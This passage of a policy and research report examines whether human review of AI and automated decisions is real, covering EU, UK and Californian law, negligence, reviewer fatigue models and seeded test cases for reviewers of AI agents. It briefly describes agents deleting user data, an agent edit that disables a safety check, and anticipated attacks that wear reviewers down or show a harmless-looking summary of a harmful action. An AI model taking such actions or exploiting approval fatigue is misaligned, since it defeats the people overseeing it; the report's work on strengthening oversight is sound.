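The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion in its 2025 paper, though the paper does not offer a legal interpretation. The EDPS rejects the assumption that human supervision is enough to stop a decision from being automated. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to oversee it accordingly. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say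 on what happened to a suspect but frequently followed the tool.

The paper's definitions are also more demanding than the law. Under them, oversight is "meaningful" if active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A qualified reviewer who considers every document but improves nothing therefore provides neither meaningful nor effective oversight.

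### The UK and California

The UK and California both distinguish real human involvement from a formality, but the UK uses a broad phrase and California a list.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define this phrase, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. It also lets ministers add detail through regulations.

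The Act also made it easier to automate decisions. Organisations can generally take significant decisions without human involvement if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations therefore have less reason to pretend that a person is involved, although doing so can still let them avoid these safeguards.

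In its guidance on AI, written under the earlier law, the ICO expects reviewers to actively check the system's recommendation, weigh it against other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated. This is a sensible use of approval rates, because it requires reviewers to explain a high rate but does not treat the rate alone as proof that the decisions were automated.

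California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they set three conditions for a person's involvement to count. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

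If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Otherwise the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person.

California's list is easier to apply than the British phrase because a business can check each condition. The second condition is the most important of the three because it concerns what the reviewer does in each case, not just what they could do. The British phrase is more flexible because a regulator could decide that a reviewer who completes every step but never influences a decision is not meaningfully involved. That would be hard to do under California's list.

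### A reviewer who approves 300 cases an hour

Imagine that a large employer uses an AI tool to recommend which job applicants to reject. A reviewer with a training certificate and the authority to reverse any recommendation approves 300 recommendations an hour. That is 12 seconds per applicant, ten times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. The screen shows the tool's score and a short summary, with the full application one click away. Reading an application properly takes four minutes, so reading all 300 would take 20 hours.

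On paper, this reviewer would appear to satisfy every rule above, because the employer could produce a job description, a training record and a signed decision for each applicant. The table shows what might happen if an authority examined the reviewer's actual work, assuming the AI Act's duties already applied to the tool.

| Rule | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Passes | The provider built a tool that someone could oversee |
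| AI Act, Article 26 | Unclear | The reviewer is competent and has authority, but may lack "support" if that includes time |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fails | The reviewer does not consider all the relevant data |
| UK 2025 Act | Probably fails | The reviewer cannot show a genuine assessment of each case |
| California's rules | Fails | The reviewer does not analyse the other relevant information |

Rejections that failed the last three tests could still be lawful, but the employer would have to treat them as automated decisions, which means telling applicants and giving them a way to challenge the result. Under the GDPR, the employer would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22. This is reasonable, because applicants would get the protections designed for people rejected by a machine.

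An authority would first have to find out how long reviewers spend on each decision, though. A rejected applicant can't tell this from the name on the letter. Someone would have to request the employer's records, from which the number of approvals per hour is easy to calculate.

Suppose a colleague spends four minutes on each application and reads everything but still misses every wrongful rejection. This colleague would probably pass all five tests. The first reviewer would fail California's test even if the tool's errors were so obvious that 12 seconds was enough to catch most of them. The rules that go beyond paperwork mostly test effort because results are harder to prove, and nobody may ever know which rejected applicants would have been good at the job.

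### Negligence

Negligence law could ask more directly whether a review does any good. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the Harvard JOLT Digest, examines oversight using the Learned Hand formula, which some American courts use to decide whether someone took reasonable care. A person or company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution when

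burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Htin argues that the formula fails for human oversight because nobody can say what the burden is. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see, no amount of effort will let a doctor verify its output. The burden is effectively infinite, so a court might find that nobody was negligent. The court might instead reason backwards from the accident and blame whoever was supposed to be watching. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

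Htin concludes that laws such as the AI Act assume abilities that reviewers don't have. A regulator that requires people to do something they cannot reliably do is "effectively mandating a breach of duty".

The formula is more useful if the right-hand side counts only the loss the precaution would have prevented. Suppose a hospital's AI tool makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 cases, each error does £20,000 of harm, and having a doctor check a case costs £5. Omitting the check looks negligent if its cost is compared with the full expected loss of £20 per case, but if the doctor would catch only one error in ten, the check prevents just £2 of that loss, which is less than it costs. The hospital should spend the money on a better precaution, such as testing the tool against later diagnoses. On this reading, a reviewer's detection rate is part of the legal question, and a hospital could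 not defend itself just by showing that a doctor had signed.

Htin proposes giving companies more specific duties. Deployers would have to train reviewers on how the system fails and design the work around what people can do, for example by having judges record their reasoning before they see a risk score. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and both groups would have to monitor and report failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.

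The last proposal could bring back the problem it is meant to solve. A developer could escape the presumption by producing documents that show it followed each step, whether or not those steps made the system any safer. Negligence law also helps only people who have already been harmed, can afford to sue and can prove what caused the harm, so it offers little to a rejected job applicant.

### What AI companies told US officials

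Most coding agents fall outside these rules. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and the GDPR, UK and California rules concern decisions about people, not whether an agent may delete a folder. But officials are starting to consider how people should oversee agents. In early 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for advice on making agents secure.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, summarises some of the replies. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, identified approval fatigue, the tendency to stop scrutinising frequent prompts, as a core weakness. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

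These companies sell agents and would benefit from fewer interruptions, but the studies described earlier support their account of the problem. Microsoft's solution is a form of exception-only oversight and shares its weaknesses.

Singapore's framework for AI agents similarly asks organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints. Bengio and colleagues list four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. They also favour relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. The amount of oversight would then depend on evidence about the agent, but an organisation would also need evidence about the people who handle the remaining requests.

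Attackers may also exploit approval fatigue. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind paper that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

The companies' replies could matter in court. A developer that told the government people stop reading prompts would find it hard to argue later that it could not have foreseen a user approving a harmful action without reading the prompt.

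### Whether open wording is a weakness

Critics say the vagueness of these laws lets organisations comply without improving anything, which is close to Green's objection to government policies that rely on human oversight. The EDPS warns that rules based on simplistic assumptions about reviewers can leave companies with duties that are unclear or lack detail. People also tend to check a system less as it becomes more reliable, and better drafting may not fix that. AI governance practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* caution that oversight is not meant to be a catch-all for managing risk.

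Open wording also has advantages. A law that required 30 seconds per case would be excessive for sorting routine invoices and far too lenient for an asylum claim. A minimum detection rate would be impossible to apply where nobody knows the right answer. General words such as "effectively" and "meaningful" let courts and regulators respond to what an organisation does in practice, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. The AI Act also requires providers to judge whether the risk that remains after all their safeguards is acceptable, so an authority could reasonably ask a provider that counts human review as a safeguard for evidence that the review works.

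So far, the GDPR supports this argument better than the AI Act does, because courts have had years to interpret it. How well the AI Act will support the argument depends largely on the oversight standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from checklists to measuring whether oversight is effective. If the final standard requires providers to test reviewers for automation bias under a realistic workload, Article 14 could come to require something close to a measurable difference. If it requires only a document describing the risk of automation bias, a provider that writes one will benefit from the presumption of conformity, and critics will find it harder to argue that the oversight is nominal.

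Outsiders have struggled to follow how these standards are written. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

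## Designing and testing review so that it works

Sending reviewers more cases gives them more chances to stop a harmful one, but leaves them less attention for each. The designer of a review process has to decide how many cases to send, as well as how to present them.

### How much to ask

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off for coding agents. A program gives each proposed action a risk score, and a person reviews every action whose score reaches a threshold. A harmful action can get through because its score is below the threshold or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

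The model assumes that a reviewer's reliability, meaning their chance of stopping a harmful action they review, depends on how many requests they have already handled:

reliability after l reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

C is capacity, the number of reviews a person can do before they start to tire. Until then they catch everything. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer is 50% reliable at the 50th review and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

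Turan applied the model to 125 actions, 83 of which Turan had judged too risky to run without approval.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Harmful actions let through at that share | Harmful actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the safest policy is to escalate 64% of the actions. That still lets 42% of the harmful ones through, but escalating everything lets through 57%.

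This is a simulation by one author, and its result follows from the fatigue curve it assumes. Turan acknowledges this and did not fit the curve to real reviewers. The actions were also deliberately difficult, and Turan labeled two-thirds of them harmful, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work.

The result also depends on the order of the requests. In the model, a later request cannot make someone less reliable on an earlier one, so if the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones to the end of the queue would never let more harm through. Nobody can sort an agent's permission prompts by risk, because they arrive as the work proceeds, but an organisation can sort a day's refunds or insurance claims before reviewing them.

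Real reviewers do not always tire as the model assumes. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. When the experts read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, their cancer detection rate did not measurably change over the session. By Turan's formula, someone with a capacity of 25 would have been at the minimum for most of that time.

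The English result doesn't rule out some decline. Its confidence interval includes a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer across 200 cases, and a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite found a fall of about 5% across the first 100. The English experts also worked at their own pace and chose when to rest.

Pace may matter more than the total number of cases. EU rules limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous baggage screening. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners worked continuously for up to an hour, and their detection rate fell over the session only when they had many bags to check per minute. In an earlier airport study cited in that paper, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of test items at first and 87% after half an hour.

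A limit on requests per hour is therefore at least as important as a limit on requests per day. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. If requests exceed it, they recommend that the organisation slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They do not suggest a number or test the idea, so an organisation would have to find its own limit by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch at different loads.

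### Remedies and the failures they address

No single change fixes every cause of nominal oversight, and the evidence for most of them is indirect.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits fixed in advance | Too many requests | One small experiment, with a discouraging result |
| Reversible actions | Mistakes that nobody can repair | Reports of incidents |
| Review of plans or batches | Requests too small to judge | Usage data and a survey |
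| Showing effects instead of commands | Prompts that leave out the danger | Reports of incidents |
| Varied warnings | Habituation | A randomised experiment |
| Judgement before the machine's answer | Automation bias | Experiments on other tasks |
| Equal effort for yes and no | Approval as the easy option | A field experiment on browser warnings |
| Breaks and rotation | Falling attention | Field studies and experiments, with mixed results |
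| Practice without the machine | Lost skill | Medical studies, with mixed results |
| Random checks of unflagged cases | Errors that never reach a person | Statistical reasoning |

### Asking less often

Fixed limits allow some actions without a request for approval and block others outright, and they apply as strictly to the thousandth action as to the first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement.

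Yan's experiment, the closest test, was discouraging because participants mostly chose rules that made the assistant ask for their approval, and a limit that produces another request leaves the work with the reviewer. Few participants chose an outright ban, so the experiment is weak evidence about bans.

Bans stop some legitimate work, and someone has to foresee what to forbid. It is easy to write a rule against deleting anything outside the project folder, but much harder to write one that covers everything the user would object to.

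Making actions reversible reduces the harm when a reviewer misses something. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and giving reviewers the authority to roll back actions, revoke an agent's access or switch to manual control. If nine in ten of the 154 requests in an average session from the *Aegis OS* logs were low-risk and reversible, those rules would leave the reviewer about 15 to read.

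A recent backup stored out of the agent's reach would have saved many of the files that users permanently lost in the incidents Zhong and colleagues collected. But backups take up storage, and queueing actions until someone can check them causes delay. Nobody can take back a leaked password or an email that someone has read. People also have to notice a mistake before they can undo it, so reversible actions still need a check afterwards.

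### Asking questions people can answer

A person who can't judge a single command may still be able to judge the plan it belongs to. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions, as described earlier. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent complete a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. The reviewer can then see how the changes affect each other, for instance that one edit turns off a safety check just before another deletes the data the check protected.

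Reviewing a batch of changes can prevent harm only if the changes have not yet taken effect. The agent therefore has to work on a copy, which suits code and documents better than payments. Reviewers can also approve a plan before the work starts, but the agent may depart from it, so the software around the agent needs to stop any action the approved plan does not cover. Reviewers are more likely to skim very large batches, so an organisation that replaces 100 approval prompts with a 3,000-line summary may gain nothing.

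Prompts can also show what an action will do instead of the command that does it. "Delete 4,312 files, including the only copy of the customer records" is easier to judge than a line of shell script. This addresses the incidents in which people could not tell from the prompt what they were approving. The share of unwanted actions that Yan's participants stopped after reading plain descriptions was much larger than the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's professional testers stopped, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

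Working out an action's effects can require a trial run on a copy, which takes time and may be impossible when the action involves an outside service. If the agent's model writes the description of an action, it may repeat any misunderstanding that led to the action. A list of affected files that the surrounding software compiles is more trustworthy.

Varied warnings have the best direct evidence of any remedy for habituation. In the app-store experiment described earlier, they greatly slowed the decline in students' performance but did not prevent it. Frequent changes can make important information harder to find, and they don't help when a request isn't worth reading.

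### Getting an independent decision

Reviewers are less likely to anchor on the machine's output if they record their own judgement before seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues add that analysts can later use these records to check how often the machine changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better.

The idea is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that makes people think analytically when they decide. Mitchell and colleagues draw on work by Buçinca and colleagues, and note early evidence that people may dislike the systems that make them rely less on AI. That work, like the evidence Green cites for preliminary decisions, concerns people who receive advice from a machine, so it may not apply to people who approve an agent's actions.

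Because the reviewer repeats the whole task, an insurer might reserve the procedure for large claims and a random sample of the rest. An agent's user often has no independent answer to give, because they have no reason to think of a particular command. They could instead state at the start which files and accounts the task should involve, then compare each request with that list.

Approving a request should take about as much work as refusing it. For decisions of similar importance, reviewers should have to give a written reason for both or for neither. The redesign of Chrome's security warning, described earlier, shows how strongly effort can affect decisions, but not whether it improves them. Equal effort may therefore remove a push towards approval without improving reviewers' judgement.

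Requiring a reason for every approval is slow, and reviewers may paste the same sentence each time. Extra clicks are no substitute, as Firefox's certificate warnings showed.

Productivity targets and conflicts of interest can also make approval easier. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to drop targets that discourage scrutiny and to keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. A hospital or bank can do this, but a developer using a coding agent reviews its work while also wanting the task finished. High-risk changes may therefore need a second reviewer.

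### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

The evidence for compulsory breaks is weaker than one might expect from the rules that require them. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, airport screeners worked through an hour-long simulated task. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without stopping. Neither group's performance fell, but the screeners who took breaks felt less distressed. This is a good reason to offer breaks, but it doesn't show that breaks help screeners catch more threats.

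Breaks may even increase false alarms. In the study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, mammogram experts recalled 4.66% of women for more tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, while detecting cancers at about the same rate. After a break, their recall rate went back up. The best explanation may be that the experts became less willing to recall women with very faint signs as a session went on, since their ability to distinguish cancers did not seem to change. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the length of their own sessions.

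Breaks probably help most where the machine sets the pace, as in Mackworth's clock test or when a reviewer watches an agent's running commentary or gets requests faster than they can comfortably answer. Breaks require extra staff to cover the gaps.

Rotation lets people rest from one task while they keep working. At many airports, screeners change position about every 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between doing a task with AI and doing it without, which would also keep them in practice.

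Another way to hold reviewers' attention is to give them work they find worthwhile. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of psychologists or computer scientists to check an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades.

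Participants also liked concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which suggests that preference alone is not a reliable guide. The workshops did not measure whether any approach caught more errors. Faas and colleagues found that people wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with colleagues. These needs bear on fitting intentions, one of the four conditions Sterz and colleagues set out. Most other remedies ignore this condition.

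Practice without AI is supposed to preserve skill, but the colonoscopy studies described earlier leave it unclear how much is enough. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people. If an insurer set aside 5% of 10,000 claims and each took 15 minutes, people would spend 125 hours on them.

The insurer could get more from those hours by choosing the claims at random and having the machine decide them too, without showing staff its answers. Staff would practise on ordinary claims, and wherever they disagreed with the machine, someone could find out which decision was right. The same 500 claims would also serve as a check for errors the machine had not flagged.

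### Checking what the system did not flag

None of the other remedies helps with errors that never reach a reviewer. Random checks can estimate how many such errors there are, but they prevent only the few they find.

In the earlier example, 9,500 of the system's 10,000 cases were unflagged. Suppose that a careful check of 500 of these finds four errors. The best estimate is then 76 errors among all 9,500, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30 to 190. If the flagged cases contain 120 errors, between 39% and 80% of all errors reach a person. A reviewer who stops 80% of the errors they see could therefore be stopping between 31% and 64% of all errors.

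Checking 2,000 cases and finding 16 errors would narrow the estimated share of errors that reach a person to between 49% and 72%, but would take four times as much work. An organisation can use its time better by checking more of the cases where a missed error would do the most harm, as long as every case has some chance of being selected and the organisation adjusts for the unequal chances when it calculates the total.

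The people who do these checks are also subject to the rare-target effect, since fewer than one in a hundred of the cases is wrong. They may miss errors and so make the system look better than it is. They need access to the full file and more time than ordinary reviewers get, and they should decide each case before they see the machine's answer.

Reid and colleagues propose a related check for AI agents. Reviewers take a sample of completed tasks and reconstruct what the agents did, why they did it and where a person could have stepped in. The organisation then measures how accurate the reconstructions are and how long they take. If reviewers cannot follow a finished task even when they have plenty of time, they are unlikely to have followed it while it was running.

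### Why approval rates and review times mislead

Approval rates are easy to collect, but they do not distinguish a reviewer who carefully checks safe requests from one who approves everything. A falling refusal rate can mean either that the reviewer has stopped reading or that the agent has improved.

Review time seems more informative, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. But people also get faster as they settle into a task, so shorter review times alone don't show that reviewers have become careless. The mammogram experts went from 73.7 seconds per woman at the start of a session to 55.1 seconds by the 200th, without a measurable loss in cancer detection.

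Mean review time can also hide how reviewers divide their time between cases. The experts took a mean of 69 seconds per woman but a median of 36, because a minority of cases took much longer. One would hope to see this pattern in reviewers who spend their time where it is needed. A reviewer who took 69 seconds over every case would have the same mean but could be less careful.

Very short review times are still useful evidence, because nobody can examine an insurance claim in 1.2 seconds. A long time proves much less, since the reviewer may have been answering email. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. Opening the file that a command will run is a better sign of review than leaving the prompt on the screen, but a person can open a file without reading it.

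These measures can prompt an investigation, but they cannot show how many harmful cases the reviewer stops, because that requires knowing which cases are harmful.

### Seeded test cases at airports

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for years. Real bombs and guns almost never appear in passengers' luggage, so a system called threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of them to some scans of real bags, usually 1% to 4%. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

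The share of these images that a screener detects estimates the screener's detection rate. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Scores on the test images predicted how well screeners detected real prohibited items carried by undercover testers. This is good evidence that the tests measure something useful, although an earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

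Test images can be easier to spot than real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 test images from an airport where staff detected 88% of them. The screeners thought 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of images with loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

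Some of these flaws matter less than they might seem to. In a later experiment with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that threats lying at an odd angle to the other contents were easier to detect (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). They estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Whether a threat seemed to pass through other objects made no clear difference to detection.

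A larger gap can arise when the test images leave out some hiding places. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which airport staff missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives. That result and the 88% come from different tests, so the difference between them does not measure the error, but it is a reason to treat a score on seeded cases as an optimistic estimate and to check it occasionally with a more realistic test.

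### Applying the method to other reviewers

An organisation that reviews claims, scans or agents' actions can build test cases from its own past mistakes. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing known errors or replayed near misses into the stream of approvals. They also suggest having people judge the historical cases with enough time and resources, then comparing those judgments with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

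Comparing reviewers' ordinary work with their work when they have ample time helps identify why they miss errors. If they catch 30 of 50 errors during ordinary work but 45 of the same kind when they have an hour for each case, most of the misses come from a lack of time or attention, and a lower workload may help. If they catch only 32 with an hour, they probably lack information or skill, and rest will make little difference. Comparing results from different points in a session can also show whether reviewers miss errors because they are tired, which was mostly not the case for Anthropic's testers.

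A test case for an agent must be harmless if the reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's study, which changed only the displayed text. A seeded insurance claim likewise needs a second check before anyone sends a letter or a payment.

Organisations should also count how often reviewers refuse safe cases, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every seeded error. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes of a screening decision: a screener can stop or clear a bag that contains a threat, and can stop or clear one that does not.

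Submitting test errors at the start, before the system decides what to escalate, tests the system's flagging as well as the reviewer. Placing them among cases already flagged tests only the reviewer. If the system flags 30 of 50 false claims and the reviewer stops 24 of those, the process as a whole has stopped 48%. But invented errors may be easier or harder to flag than the system's real ones, so this test does not replace random checks.

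### How many test cases are enough

Small tests give imprecise estimates of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded cases, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 67% to 89%. The table shows the interval for other numbers of cases at the same measured rate.

| Seeded cases | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
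| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Fifty cases are enough to show that someone is doing much better than Anthropic's testers, who scored 13.6%, but too few to rank colleagues. If one person catches 40 and another catches 35, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A 2025 study of airport screeners by Buser and colleagues found that scores based on about 100 test images per screener had a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. They say reliability should be at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if a score has consequences for the individual.

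A standard formula predicts how reliability, r, changes when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A test with a reliability of 0.7 at 100 images would need about 170 images to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. If 3% of an agent's requests were test cases and a user saw 154 requests per session, the user would need about 11 sessions to see 50 test cases and about 84 to see 390. By then, the user's habits or the agent may have changed.

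Testing a whole team is faster than testing each reviewer separately. If ten reviewers see 50 cases each, the 500 results are enough to estimate the team's average detection rate to within about four percentage points. A safety case usually needs that average rather than individual scores, but a team can have a good average even if one reviewer approves everything.

### Surveillance, gaming and the apparent base rate

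Testing reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Reviewers may accept tests more readily if a missed case leads to a break, a change of task or more training, and if managers see results only for the team. But these protections make it harder to remove someone who repeatedly misses serious errors.

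Scores that affect pay or jobs also give people a reason to game them. Screeners say they can sometimes recognise a test image because it looks artificial, and someone who looks for those signs may overlook a real weapon. Reviewers of an agent's actions could learn that any command unrelated to the task is a test. Tests are harder to recognise if they are realistic and replaced often. The airport in the 2025 study replaced at least a tenth of its test images every year, which means continually making new ones.

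Seeded cases also make harmful requests seem more common to reviewers. If 0.2% of requests are really harmful and the organisation makes another 3% into tests, about 15 of every 16 harmful-looking requests are tests. Because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, the tests may improve the performance they are meant to measure. Airports want this effect, but it is misleading if an organisation tests its staff for one month a year and assumes that they do as well in the other eleven.

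Using fewer tests reduces the distortion but slows measurement. At one test per 500 requests, which would only double the base rate in this example, a person would need to answer 25,000 requests to see 50 tests. The alternative is to run the tests permanently, as airports do. The measured detection rate then applies to the conditions in which people work, but reviewers have to answer about 3% more requests.
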